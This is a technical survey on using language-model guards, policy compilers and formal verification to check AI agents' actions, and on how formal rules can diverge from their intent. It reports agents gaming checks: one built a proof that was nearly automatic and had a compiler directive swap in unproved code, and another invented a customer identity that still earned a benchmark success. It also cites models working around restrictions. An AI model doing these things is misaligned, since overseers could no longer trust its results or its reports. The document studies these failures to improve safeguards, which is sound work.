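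The main argument for letting a model interpret the policy is that it can apply a rule according to its purpose, even in situations nobody listed. When Yu and colleagues gave a model the whole document, it flagged 14 calls that their rules had passed, under clauses that nobody had turned into code. One call, for instance, changed the origin or destination of a trip, and another cancelled a booking for a reason the insurance didn't cover. The model also correctly classed three cabin changes as allowed when the faulty basic economy rule had blocked them, though it interpreted the same clause wrongly in a fourth case.

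But a model's judgement can depend on things that should not affect it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested this with 19 guards, most of them language models that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. For 1,220 recorded actions, they translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and the correct answer stayed the same, so a guard that responded only to the substance would have given the same verdict in every language.

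Translation changed up to 12.1% of a guard's verdicts. As a control, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also made trivial changes to the spacing in the English text, and the worst guard's rate was 10.5 percentage points higher than with those changes. Rarer languages generally had a larger effect. The kind of error tended to depend on the guard's size:

- Some medium-sized open models blocked more harmless actions. For Nemotron 3.5 30B, the share of harmless actions blocked rose by 5 points in Amharic.
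- Some small models missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer in Amharic.
- The leading commercial models changed by about one point at most.

Guards built to judge agents' actions were the most sensitive. One Turkish translation caused a guard called TS-Guard to block 92% of the steps in the affected task, up from 12%. Rewording the request in English had less effect, so the problem is mainly the language rather than the phrasing.

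Some of the changed verdicts were improvements. ShieldAgent, the guard with the most changed verdicts, blocked fewer harmless actions after translation. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because the agent's notes stayed in English and many of the changed verdicts were in cases where those notes repeated the request. An agent that receives a request in Turkish might write its notes in Turkish too.

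Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable because it made no use of the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. Such a guard can't be misled by the request's language, but it also can't enforce a rule against doing things the user did not ask for.

Even without translation, capable models interpret the same principles differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

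In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge model o3 rated this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the principle of factual accuracy because it left out well-established theories. In another case, a user asked the model to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini rated the refusal acceptable, citing a principle that lets the model push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude rated it a violation because the document allows users to have their own texts transformed.

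Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness. If the people who wrote the document never decided these two cases, neither judge mistranslated it. The judges probably agree more often on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to make two values conflict.

They also compared twelve models' responses to these requests and found substantial differences on more than 70,000 of them. Some of the disagreement came from conflicts within the document. For example, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid providing dangerous information. If a researcher asks for something that could be misused, either helping or refusing can violate one of these principles. Whoever codes an automatic gate would have to resolve such a conflict in advance,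 whereas a model resolves it separately for each request, and not always in the same way.

### Safe steps and unsafe tasks

Even a check that judges single actions well may not make the whole task safe. If a check catches 94% of forbidden actions and an agent attempts ten of them in a conversation, the chance that at least one gets through is about 46%, assuming the misses are independent. An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach its goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models worked around restrictions.

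A survey by Dantas and colleagues suggests that this problem is serious. It reports that a verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding different ways to break the rules, and call it the "verifier tax". They note that the finding rests on a single study that nobody has yet replicated.

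That study is by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two small open models on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Yu and colleagues used. In one version, the agent acted freely. In another, the same language model also planned each step and checked it against the policy before it ran. If the check failed, the agent could revise its proposal. The results were:

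| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The share of tasks completed safely was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking cannot have caused the low share. The 94% figure comes from only one of these settings, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The paper also describes this figure inconsistently, in one place as the share of forbidden proposals that the verifier caught and in another as a share of conversations.

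Refusals had little effect on whether the agents completed their tasks. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of conversations without refusals or technical errors, and in 18.7% of those with refusals but no technical errors. The clearest drawback was extra computation, since the versions with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

The main problem in the shop was that GPT-OSS-20B made up identifying details. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the system accepted the lookup, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. After such a lookup, every later step can look correct on its own, because the agent has apparently identified the customer. Sah and colleagues found that a verifier that reads only the text has trouble telling an invented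 identifier from a real one.

The result may not hold for stronger models or better gates. In Yu and colleagues' shop tests, the gate raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 41.0% to 47.8%, while the number of changes to the data barely fell. If one "yes" is allowed to cover several actions, the share without the gate was already 47.1%, so the gate barely helped but did no harm.

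Sah and colleagues propose that code should check where each identifier came from, which would have stopped the lookup of John Doe. In one passage, they suggest rejecting any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool call. Taken literally, that would block the first lookup in every conversation, because the name and zip code have to come from the customer. The check must therefore also accept what the customer has typed, and it can't verify that the name is the customer's own.

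## What can still be wrong after formal verification, and which checks on the rule reveal it?

A language model that checks an agent's actions can miss an obvious violation. Formal verification avoids such lapses because a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument that covers all possible inputs. But the proof shows only that a particular program meets a particular specification under certain assumptions. Even when the proof is valid, the software can fail if the program that runs isn't the one in the proof, the specification leaves out something people care about, or an assumption is false.

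A proof can be about a different program from the one that runs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the development of a benchmark in which AI agents write programs and prove them correct in Lean, a language for both. One task was to find the length of the shortest route through a network. The agent defined its function as "whatever answer satisfies the specification", which made the proof almost automatic but gave the computer nothing to run. It then added a directive that made the compiler substitute an ordinary route-finding algorithm, about which the agent had proved nothing. The algorithm gave the right answers on 20,440 test networks, so testing would not have exposed the substitution. The benchmark now rejects programs that contain this directive.

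### Faults in proved software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to stay in agreement. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
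|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The protocols themselves | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the surroundings. One system, Chapar, is supposed to ensure that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Suppose Anna stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Ben reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network delivers Anna's first message again, Chapar stores "NA" again, and Clara sees Ben's reply but not the request he was replying to. The algorithm relied on the network being reliable, which Jackson and Zave would call a domain assumption. That assumption was false because the program used UDP, which can lose or repeat messages.

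Other bugs were like the one in the control loop that treated a missing light-curtain reading as "clear". When a server in the Verdi system restarted and failed to open its file of saved data, it carried on without the data, as if the file didn't exist. A tool for the IronFleet system read the verifier's error count but not the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed, so it accepted any program whenever the prover crashed. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

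One specification bug concerned duplicate requests. IronFleet's server carries out a repeated request only once, so sending "add 1" twice doesn't add 2. The specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because they understood "linearizability", the technical term for the guarantee, differently.

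A compiler's correctness proof also relies on things it does not check. CompCert translates C programs into assembly code, a textual form of the processor's instructions. Its proof guarantees that the assembly code behaves like the C program, provided that the C program does nothing the language leaves undefined. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists what the proof takes for granted, including the proof assistant Coq, the formal descriptions of C and the assembly language, the code that prints each instruction as text, and the separate programs that turn this text into a file the computer can run.

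Several of these parts contained bugs. In a version of CompCert for one family of processors, the printing code wrote "and" in place of the rare instruction "nand", which gives the opposite result. On four other types of processor, an unproved routine for copying memory sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

Another fault produced no wrong code but could have done so later. Some of CompCert's instructions stand for several processor instructions, which keep intermediate results in spare registers (small storage locations inside the processor). The formal description must list every register these instructions overwrite, but on several processors the list was incomplete. It sometimes omitted the register that holds a function's return address. CompCert happened not to rely on that register at those points. If someone had added a common optimisation that leaves the return address there,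 the compiler would have produced wrong code and every proof would still have succeeded.

A more recent test was of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte gives back the original. In April 2026, a Claude agent searched the program for bugs without being able to see the proofs, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found two bugs that the proofs did not cover, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

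A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either bug if its header gave an absurdly large size for the data inside. One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads headers. It tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, so a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The other was in Lean's runtime system, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the computer can represent here, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write past the end of them.

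Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's header-reading code, and every Lean proof assumes that the runtime works. The theorem about compressing and decompressing applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker can create any file. That theorem alone would hold even for a program that stored everything uncompressed, although lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

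In all three cases, the proved parts held up well. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three proved systems, compared with 12 reported within one year in four widely used systems without proofs. The comparison is rough, because the unproved systems have many more features and users. The fuzzing result is weaker evidence that proofs help, because the fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean's design prevents even in programs without proofs.

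Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record to redundancy. A proved component can have a fault in a proved property only if the program contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it. This is unlikely when the mistakes are independent, but more likely when both come from the same misreading, as they can in VeriGuard.

Ordinary testing can find many of the faults around a proof, and the researchers' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Faulty specifications need other checks. Some require only the formal rule and the program or model it applies to, without any statement of what the rule was meant to say. Yu and colleagues used structural checks of this kind to reject unworkable rules for AI agents.

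### Rules that pass because nothing happens

Suppose that every request to use a printer must eventually lead to a grant:

`always(request implies eventually grant)`

An engineer checks this rule on a model of the printer in which, by mistake, no request can ever occur. The rule is vacuous in this model, because `request` is always false and the implication is therefore always true. The verifier reports success, and would do so even if the printer never granted anything.

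To detect this, the engineer can replace part of the formula with something that makes it harder to satisfy, and check it again. Replacing `eventually grant` with `false` gives:

`always(request implies false)`

This check passes only if no run of the model contains a request. If it passes, the model satisfied the original rule for reasons unrelated to grants. If it fails, the verifier can produce a run that contains a request, which shows the engineer that the rule applies to at least one run.

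The engineer can also replace `request` with `true`, which gives `always(eventually grant)`. A model that passes this version keeps issuing grants whether or not anyone requests one. That might be a mistake, or the printer might offer every user a turn, so someone has to decide which it is.

For the robot cell's rule, `always(beam_broken implies not moving)`, the same replacements give `always(not beam_broken)` and `always(not moving)`. A model passes the first if its light curtain never reports an interruption, and the second if its arm never moves, like the one bolted to the floor. The test would also have exposed the formula with the missing *always* in Gleirscher and Calinescu's welding cell, because that formula would still pass with `false` in place of `hazard_registered`.

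In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used a simpler form of this check on aws-c-common, a library of basic C functions that many of Amazon's other programs use. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs for it. Each states assumptions about the input, calls a function, and asserts what must be true afterwards. Priya and colleagues spent a year adapting these proofs to other verification tools. Of the seven faults they describe, six were in the specifications and their supporting code, and several had been there for at least two years.

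Their check asks whether any run can reach each assertion. It exposed a fault in the proof for a function that swaps two entries in a queue. In simplified form, the specification contained this:

```
if a < b - 5 and a >= b + 5:
    assert c > 0
```

No number can be both below b − 5 and at least b + 5, so the assertion never ran and could never fail. The condition should have used "or" instead of "and". Amazon's tools had reported that the proof never reached the assertion, but apparently nobody noticed. Such reports are easy to overlook because some lines are unreached for good reasons and no score clearly indicates a failure.

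The check also led indirectly to a more important fault in the specification of a valid byte buffer. A byte buffer is a block of memory with a capacity and a length, which is the amount currently in use. The specification required enough memory for the length instead of the capacity, so a buffer with length 0, capacity 100 and no memory counted as valid. Unit tests had not revealed the fault because every correct buffer also meets the weaker condition.

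Priya and colleagues first assumed that the computer never runs out of memory, and the check showed that this assumption left some assertions unreachable. When they allowed requests for memory to fail, one proof failed and led them to the mistake. Their report prompted Amazon to review all its proofs of this type, which uncovered many other problems.

An assertion can run every time and still test the wrong thing. One proof in the library concerned a function that multiplies two numbers and reports when the product is too large to store, but the assertion checked whether their *sum* was too large. To save computing time, the engineers had restricted the first number to zero or the largest possible value, and the assertion happened to hold for those two values. It would have failed if both numbers were 2³², since their product is too large for 64 bits but their sum is not. Priya and colleagues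 found the mistake when they removed the restriction, which their faster tool didn't need.

### Rules that cannot all be true

Contradictory assumptions also make a proof worthless, since anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found examples in collections of math problems that researchers use to test AI provers. One problem involved the smallest period of a sequence, the smallest number of steps after which it repeats. The formal version required that no smaller number, including zero, be a period. Every sequence trivially repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could meet the requirement, and a prover could derive any conclusion without doing the mathematics.

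The researchers ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collections. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they also proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

Contradictions between the things a program must *do* have a different effect, because no program can meet them all. A human programmer might notice and complain, but in a test of AI agents the result looks like a failure by the agent. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents submit a proof that the task itself is faulty. An agent can prove any of the following:

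- The reference program, which is supposed to be correct, violates the specifications.
- No possible program meets a particular specification.
- A group of specifications contradict one another, although each can be met alone.

Ye and colleagues used this method while developing the benchmark, which contains 2,705 specifications in 43 repositories, and found 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories. They also found six groups of specifications that contradicted one another, and have since repaired all of them.

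One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text using letters, digits and two symbols, with equals signs as padding at the end. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding. Another required it to reject all characters whose codes lie between those of the permitted groups, including everything between "9" (code 57) and "A" (code 65). The code for "=" is 61, so the function had to both accept and reject it. The authors had reviewed these specifications by hand without noticing the conflict. They fixed the second one by making an exception for "=".

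This kind of direct conflict accounted for only one of the 38 faults. Another 18 were mistranslations of a definition or its meaning, 16 of them in a single repository. In 17 more cases, the specification lacked a necessary condition. For example, some specifications required that combining two rows of bits leave the length of the first unchanged, but the reference program cuts the result to the length of the shorter row. These specifications should have applied only to rows of equal length. In the remaining two cases, the specification and the reference program didn't match.

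The audit used two AI agents. One found 33 of the faults and the other found 30, with 25 in common. If the agents had searched independently and every fault had been equally easy to find, this overlap would suggest that together they missed only about two. But the agents probably tend to miss the same faults, so more may remain. The estimate also doesn't count specifications that are too weak but that a program can still meet.

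### Damaging the program on purpose

One way to check for a weak specification is to introduce a mistake into the program and see whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification may not cover what the altered code was meant to do. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this check for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to the code and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them.

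One of their examples is a program that lists the elements two arrays have in common. In simplified form, its specification is:

`for every x: x in result implies (x in a and x in b)`

If someone deletes the lines that add elements to the result, the program always returns an empty list. It still passes verification, because the specification requires only that every returned element be in both arrays. The specification should have used "if and only if" instead of "implies". A vacuity test on the original program would not reveal the problem, because that program returns elements and the rule applies to them.

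MutDafny makes 40 kinds of small change to Dafny programs, such as swapping two variables, replacing `<` with `<=`, or deleting a statement. Amaral and colleagues took 30 of these from tools for other languages and derived the other ten from past fixes to Dafny code. They generated 118,458 altered versions, known as mutants, from 794 programs. On average, a program's specifications caught 82% of its mutants, not counting those that were invalid or took too long to verify. In total, 30,459 mutants passed verification.

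An altered program that still passes verification doesn't prove that the specification is weak, since some changes don't affect what the program does. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one behaves the same whether it continues while `i < n` or while `i != n`, as long as `n` isn't negative. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these surviving mutants from 24 programs by hand. They found that 157 behaved exactly like the original, and they couldn't classify 50. The other 77 revealed five weak specifications. The work took one person eight hours, or roughly an hour and a half for each weak specification.

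Three of the five specifications had the same fault as the array example. The fourth, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, didn't require the value to be in the tree afterwards. The fifth, for a program that adds up the common divisors of two numbers, required only that each common divisor be lower than the result. The common divisors of 12 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. A program that left out the 1 would return 11 and still satisfy the specification.

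Four of the five weak specifications therefore accept a program that returns nothing or changes nothing. These results may not indicate how common such faults are in large industrial projects, because the 24 programs averaged only about 50 lines and language models had written four of the five programs with weak specifications.

Single small changes may also miss gaps in larger systems. Fonseca and colleagues had tried a similar method on IronFleet, using a tool that disabled random pieces of code. They rediscovered that the server could stop filtering duplicate requests and still pass verification. But IronFleet's proofs link two descriptions of the program, so the tool had to make matching changes in both, which took an average of 8,015 attempts for one function.

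AI agents can expose a missing requirement by looking for a program that is easy to prove correct. One task in Ye and colleagues' benchmark is to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient but complicated method. Three of the four agent configurations they tested instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it met every specification. Its answers would be correct, but no specification limited its running time. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would have to compare about 2.4 quintillion assignments.

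### A good rule for the wrong gate

Suppose the fence around the robot cell has a maintenance gate as well as the opening for loading parts. An engineer who is supposed to write a rule protecting anyone in the cell thinks only of the gate, and writes:

`always(gate_open implies not moving)`

The rule that the arm must stop when the gate opens passes all three checks, but it doesn't protect a worker who walks in through the loading opening. The rule is not vacuous, because the gate sometimes opens and the arm sometimes moves. It doesn't contradict any other rule. It also passes the mutation test, because the verifier reports a violation if someone deletes the line of code that stops the arm when the gate opens. These checks compare the rule with the program and with other rules, but finding this mistake requires comparing the rule with the original requirement that the arm must not move while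 a person is in the cell.

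## How can a formal rule be compared with what its author meant?

To discover that the rule about the maintenance gate is wrong, someone has to think of a situation where it disagrees with the requirement, such as a worker walking in through the loading opening. Ideally, a rule and the sentence behind it would agree in every situation. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of agreement for robot instructions. A formula is equivalent to an instruction if exactly the same plans satisfy both. This definition rules out both formulas that are too weak and formulas that are too strong.

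Nobody can check this condition directly. A computer can compare two formulas by searching for a run that satisfies one and violates the other, but it can't do this with an English sentence. Turning the sentence into a formula first would raise the same question about that formula. Only the author can say what the sentence means for a particular run, and there are far too many runs to ask about. Three true-or-false predicates give a system eight possible states, and therefore 8⁵ = 32,768 runs of only five steps. Lahiri calls the distance between an informal request and a program's exact behaviour the "intent gap", and points out that only the user can say whether a specification has closed it.

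Practical methods therefore check a small part of the condition, or use a language model in place of the author.

### Translating the rule back into English

People who have just read "sort the list" expect the formula below it to describe sorting, and may not notice that the formula covers only half of the task. Language models have the same tendency. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this by dividing the work between two models. One is given only the formal rule and writes in plain English what the rule guarantees. The other compares this description with the requirement, without seeing the rule, and either confirms that they match or names the difference.

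One requirement in their tests says that a method removes the front element of an array `a` and returns the resulting array `c`. The contract, written in Dafny, was:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

Positions in an array start at 0, and a slice excludes its upper limit, so this contract keeps everything except the last element. For the array 5, 8, 2, the method should return 8, 2, but the contract requires 5, 8, so a program that returns 5, 8 passes verification. The mistake is easy to overlook because the slice has the right length. The describing model wrote that `c` contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge reported that the contract removes an element from the wrong end.

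Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Of these, 362 were Dafny contracts, and the rest were competition mathematics problems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In 1,380 pairs the requirement and the statement did not match, mostly because someone had deliberately changed the statement, for example by negating it. In about a third of all pairs, the researchers had rewritten the statement without changing its meaning, for example by adding a double negation. Without these rewrites, a judge could have scored well just by spotting edited statements.

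The scores below are the average of two shares, the matching pairs that the judge accepted and the mismatched pairs that it rejected:

| | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| One model sees both texts, with hints | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Claimcheck | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

The hints list harmless rewrites and common errors. Because claimcheck's judge also receives them, the fair comparison is with the second row, where the gain is 4.2 to 6.0 points.

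Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of mismatches, while the single model with hints caught 95.9%. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but a missed mismatch can put a dangerous rule into service, so the average score overstates the tool's value for safety rules in this case.

Hiding the requirement from the describing model helps catch mismatches. When Amster and colleagues also gave the model the requirement, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, as one would expect if the description had begun to repeat the requirement.

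The benefit of the second step depends on the judge. The researchers repeated the test with other judges, using a variant in which the judge also sees the formal statement. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two steps raised the score in Lean from 54.7% to 82.2%. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, a single call with hints scored between 92.2% and 95.6%, and the two steps changed this by less than a percentage point. The standard version might still help a strong judge slightly, since it scored 1.4 to 4.5 points higher than this variant in the main test. But in the three proof languages, a single call to Gemini without hints scored higher than the full two-step tool with its original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

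Deliberate edits may also be easier to catch than real mistakes. Most of the mismatches in Isabelle and Rocq are negated theorems, and a negation is easy to notice. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier test on Lean statements that language models had written, in which back-translation did worse than direct comparison (F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.85). That test used DeepSeek-V3, a much older model.

Back-translation also repeats whatever names the rule uses, a weakness that better models won't remove. The rule `always(person_in_cell implies not moving)` is translated back as "the arm never moves while a person is in the cell", which matches the requirement. But if an engineer has connected `person_in_cell` to the light curtain, a worker standing past the curtain is still in danger. To reveal this, the description would have to include what makes each predicate true, which Jackson wanted engineers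 to write down.

### Asking about runs on which the candidates disagree

Even experts misread short formulas, so an author's approval of a formula is weak evidence that it is right. Authors can usually judge more easily whether a single run of the system is acceptable. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARTEMIS that uses such judgments. A language model proposes many candidate formulas for a sentence, and a program finds runs that some candidates allow and others forbid. The author accepts or rejects each run, and every answer eliminates the candidates inconsistent with it.

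One of their examples comes from Lockheed Martin. If an aircraft exceeds certain sensor limits, the system "shall latch an autopilot pullup". The phrase doesn't say whether the pull-up must begin at once or one step later, or how long it must last, and ARTEMIS had nine candidates for it. Suppose the aircraft exceeds the limit at step 1 and the author sees this run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
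| Pull-up | off | on | on |

If the author accepts the run, that eliminates the candidate "immediately"; rejecting it eliminates "at the next step". ARTEMIS looks for runs that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so either answer eliminates about half of them. Three answers were enough to choose among the nine candidates. An earlier system, LTLTalk, compares candidates two at a time and might have needed eight answers.

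The difference grows with the number of candidates, because repeated halving takes only about log₂ n questions for n candidates. For one requirement, the language model produced 726 different candidates before one was acceptable, and narrowing these down by halving takes about ten questions. In the tests, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 runs for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. On average, LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many runs as ARTEMIS, and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than ten candidates. ARTEMIS's questions were also simpler, because it splits a sentence into parts and asks about one part at a time. The average run had about three variables and three steps.

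ARTEMIS also improves the candidates themselves by having the language model rewrite each sentence in a restricted form of English, such as "whenever limit, at next point pullup", instead of writing temporal logic directly. Each pattern in this restricted English has a fixed formula. Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements for medical ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems. They counted a requirement as a success if at least one of ten attempts matched a formula that experts considered acceptable. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best existing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1.

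The researchers had a program answer every question in the author's place, according to an expert's formula, so they did not measure how well people answer. A real author will sometimes accept a run by mistake and eliminate the right candidate.

The method also works only if one of the candidates is correct. The language model produced no acceptable formula in 1,000 attempts for 31 of the 218 requirements (14.2%). Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates before they counted the questions, so the correct formula was always available in that test. In practice, the author could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula, because the questions only distinguish between candidates. If every candidate for the robot cell mentions the maintenance gate and none mentions the loading opening, they all give the same result for a worker who walks in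 through the opening, so ARTEMIS never generates a question about that case.

### Translating the same sentence many times

Consulting the author about every sentence takes time. An alternative is to have a language model translate the same sentence repeatedly and treat disagreement between its answers as a warning. Sundarsingh and colleagues use this idea to provide a statistical guarantee.

ConformalNL2LTL builds a formula one piece at a time. At each step, it queries a language model several times for the next operator or predicate and uses each answer's share as a rough measure of confidence. In one example, a robot must pick up a red box and put it in storage. Three quarters of the valid answers for the next predicate named the red box, and one quarter named a green bottle. The system keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 30%, only the red box remains,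 and the system continues. At 20%, the green bottle also remains, so the system queries a second language model. If the two models still have more than one answer in common, a person chooses.

The system sets the threshold using practice sentences for which people have already supplied the right formula. For each sentence, it records the lowest share that a right answer received from either model at any step. If the user wants at least 95% of translations to be right and there are 99 practice sentences, the system chooses a threshold that would have kept the right answer at every step for at least 95 of them. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates as high as 99% in experiments. In one comparison, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed a person's help from 36.5% to 4%.

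The guarantee holds only if new sentences come from the same source as the practice sentences, and if the person recognises the right answer when asked. It is also an average over all sentences. If 5% of a robot's instructions are prohibitions, the system could mistranslate every one of them and still reach its 95% target. A guarantee for prohibitions would require a separate set of practice sentences for them.

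Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, aim only for a formula that implies the requirement, which is easier than equivalence and enough for safety. Every run the formula allows must also be one the requirement allows, so the formula can be too strong but not too weak. They ask a language model for ten translations and join the distinct ones with "and". This can only make the rule stricter, so one sufficiently strict translation is enough, as long as the translations don't contradict each other. Incomplete translations can also complement each other. If one stops the arm when the gate is open and another stops it when the beam is broken, the combined rule covers both entrances.

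In a pilot with 40 requirements, only 46% of the individual translations were equivalent to the intended formula, but the combination of ten implied it for 80% of the requirements. This is a large improvement, but ten independent attempts would do much better. If each translation had a 54% chance of being wrong regardless of the others, all ten would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time (0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.002), whereas the combination failed for 20% of the requirements.

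The gain was smaller on the main benchmark, which has 4,736 sentences about a vehicle that moves between coloured regions. The most frequent translation alone implied the intended rule for 72.6% of the sentences, and combining all the different translations raised this to 82.2%. Very few of the remaining failures were due to contradictions between translations, because 99.5% of the combined rules could be satisfied. For about 17% of the sentences, there was therefore at least one run that every translation allowed and the intended rule forbade.

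Errors of this kind survive because the ten translations come from the same model, instructions and list of predicates. In the pilot, ten translations had only 2.3 different meanings on average. If the list for the robot cell contains `beam_broken` but nothing that represents a person inside, all ten translations will refer to the beam, and joining them won't protect anyone who has already passed it. An error also survives if a sentence has two readings and the model always chooses the wrong one. Agreement among the translations shows that the model is consistent, but a consistent misreading would produce the same agreement.

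Bayat and Jungers measure the remaining errors. They use 300 practice specifications with known formulas to decide how many translations to combine, and their system refuses to produce a controller if it can't satisfy the combined rule. When they limited the risk to 15%, the system produced a controller for 84.6% of the requirements, and 13.5% of all requirements led to a controller whose rule was not strict enough. With a single translation, that second figure was 22.7%. Refusals count as safe in this measure, so the share of controllers with a rule that was not strict enough is higher, at about 16% of those produced under the 15% limit. When the researchers lowered the limit to 10%, the system refused every requirement.

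The method checks only whether a rule is strict enough, so it also misses cases where a combined rule forbids something the author wanted to allow.

### Replaying what an agent has already done

Recorded behaviour can reveal rules that forbid too much, because a new rule should not block most of the work an agent has already completed without any gate. Yu and colleagues use this as a final check on the rules that their compiler, NOMOS, produces from written policies. They replay old conversations, apply the new rules to each tool call, and count the calls each rule would have refused in conversations where the agent completed its task. The replay needs no language model or specially written tests.

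They found a serious error this way while developing the compiler. A telecom company's policy told the agent always to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into:

```
type:      FORBIDDEN
predicate: overdue_bill_outstanding
tool:      send_payment_request
```

This rule blocks payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. It passes the structural checks because the tool and the predicate both exist and are compatible. In the replay, it refused 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests.

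The compiler had attached the same predicate to `resume_line`, which restores a customer's phone line. It blocked none of 44 calls to that tool, and Yu and colleagues kept it there as a correct restriction. Deleting the predicate everywhere would have removed a useful rule along with the harmful one, so the repair has to be limited to one predicate on one tool.

The test raises an alarm only if a rule refuses at least 90% of such calls. None of the airline or shop rules reached this level, so the test did not flag the basic economy rule that wrongly blocks cabin changes. A rule that is wrong in only some cases can stay well below the alarm level. The replay also can't reveal a rule that is too weak, because a rule that never blocks anything always passes.

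A completed task does not prove that every call in it was allowed. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) audited 1,368 recorded conversations from the shop benchmark. In 13 conversations that received full marks, the agent had looked up products before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids. A correct rule would refuse those calls, but a replay would count the refusals as errors.

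### Three cancellations

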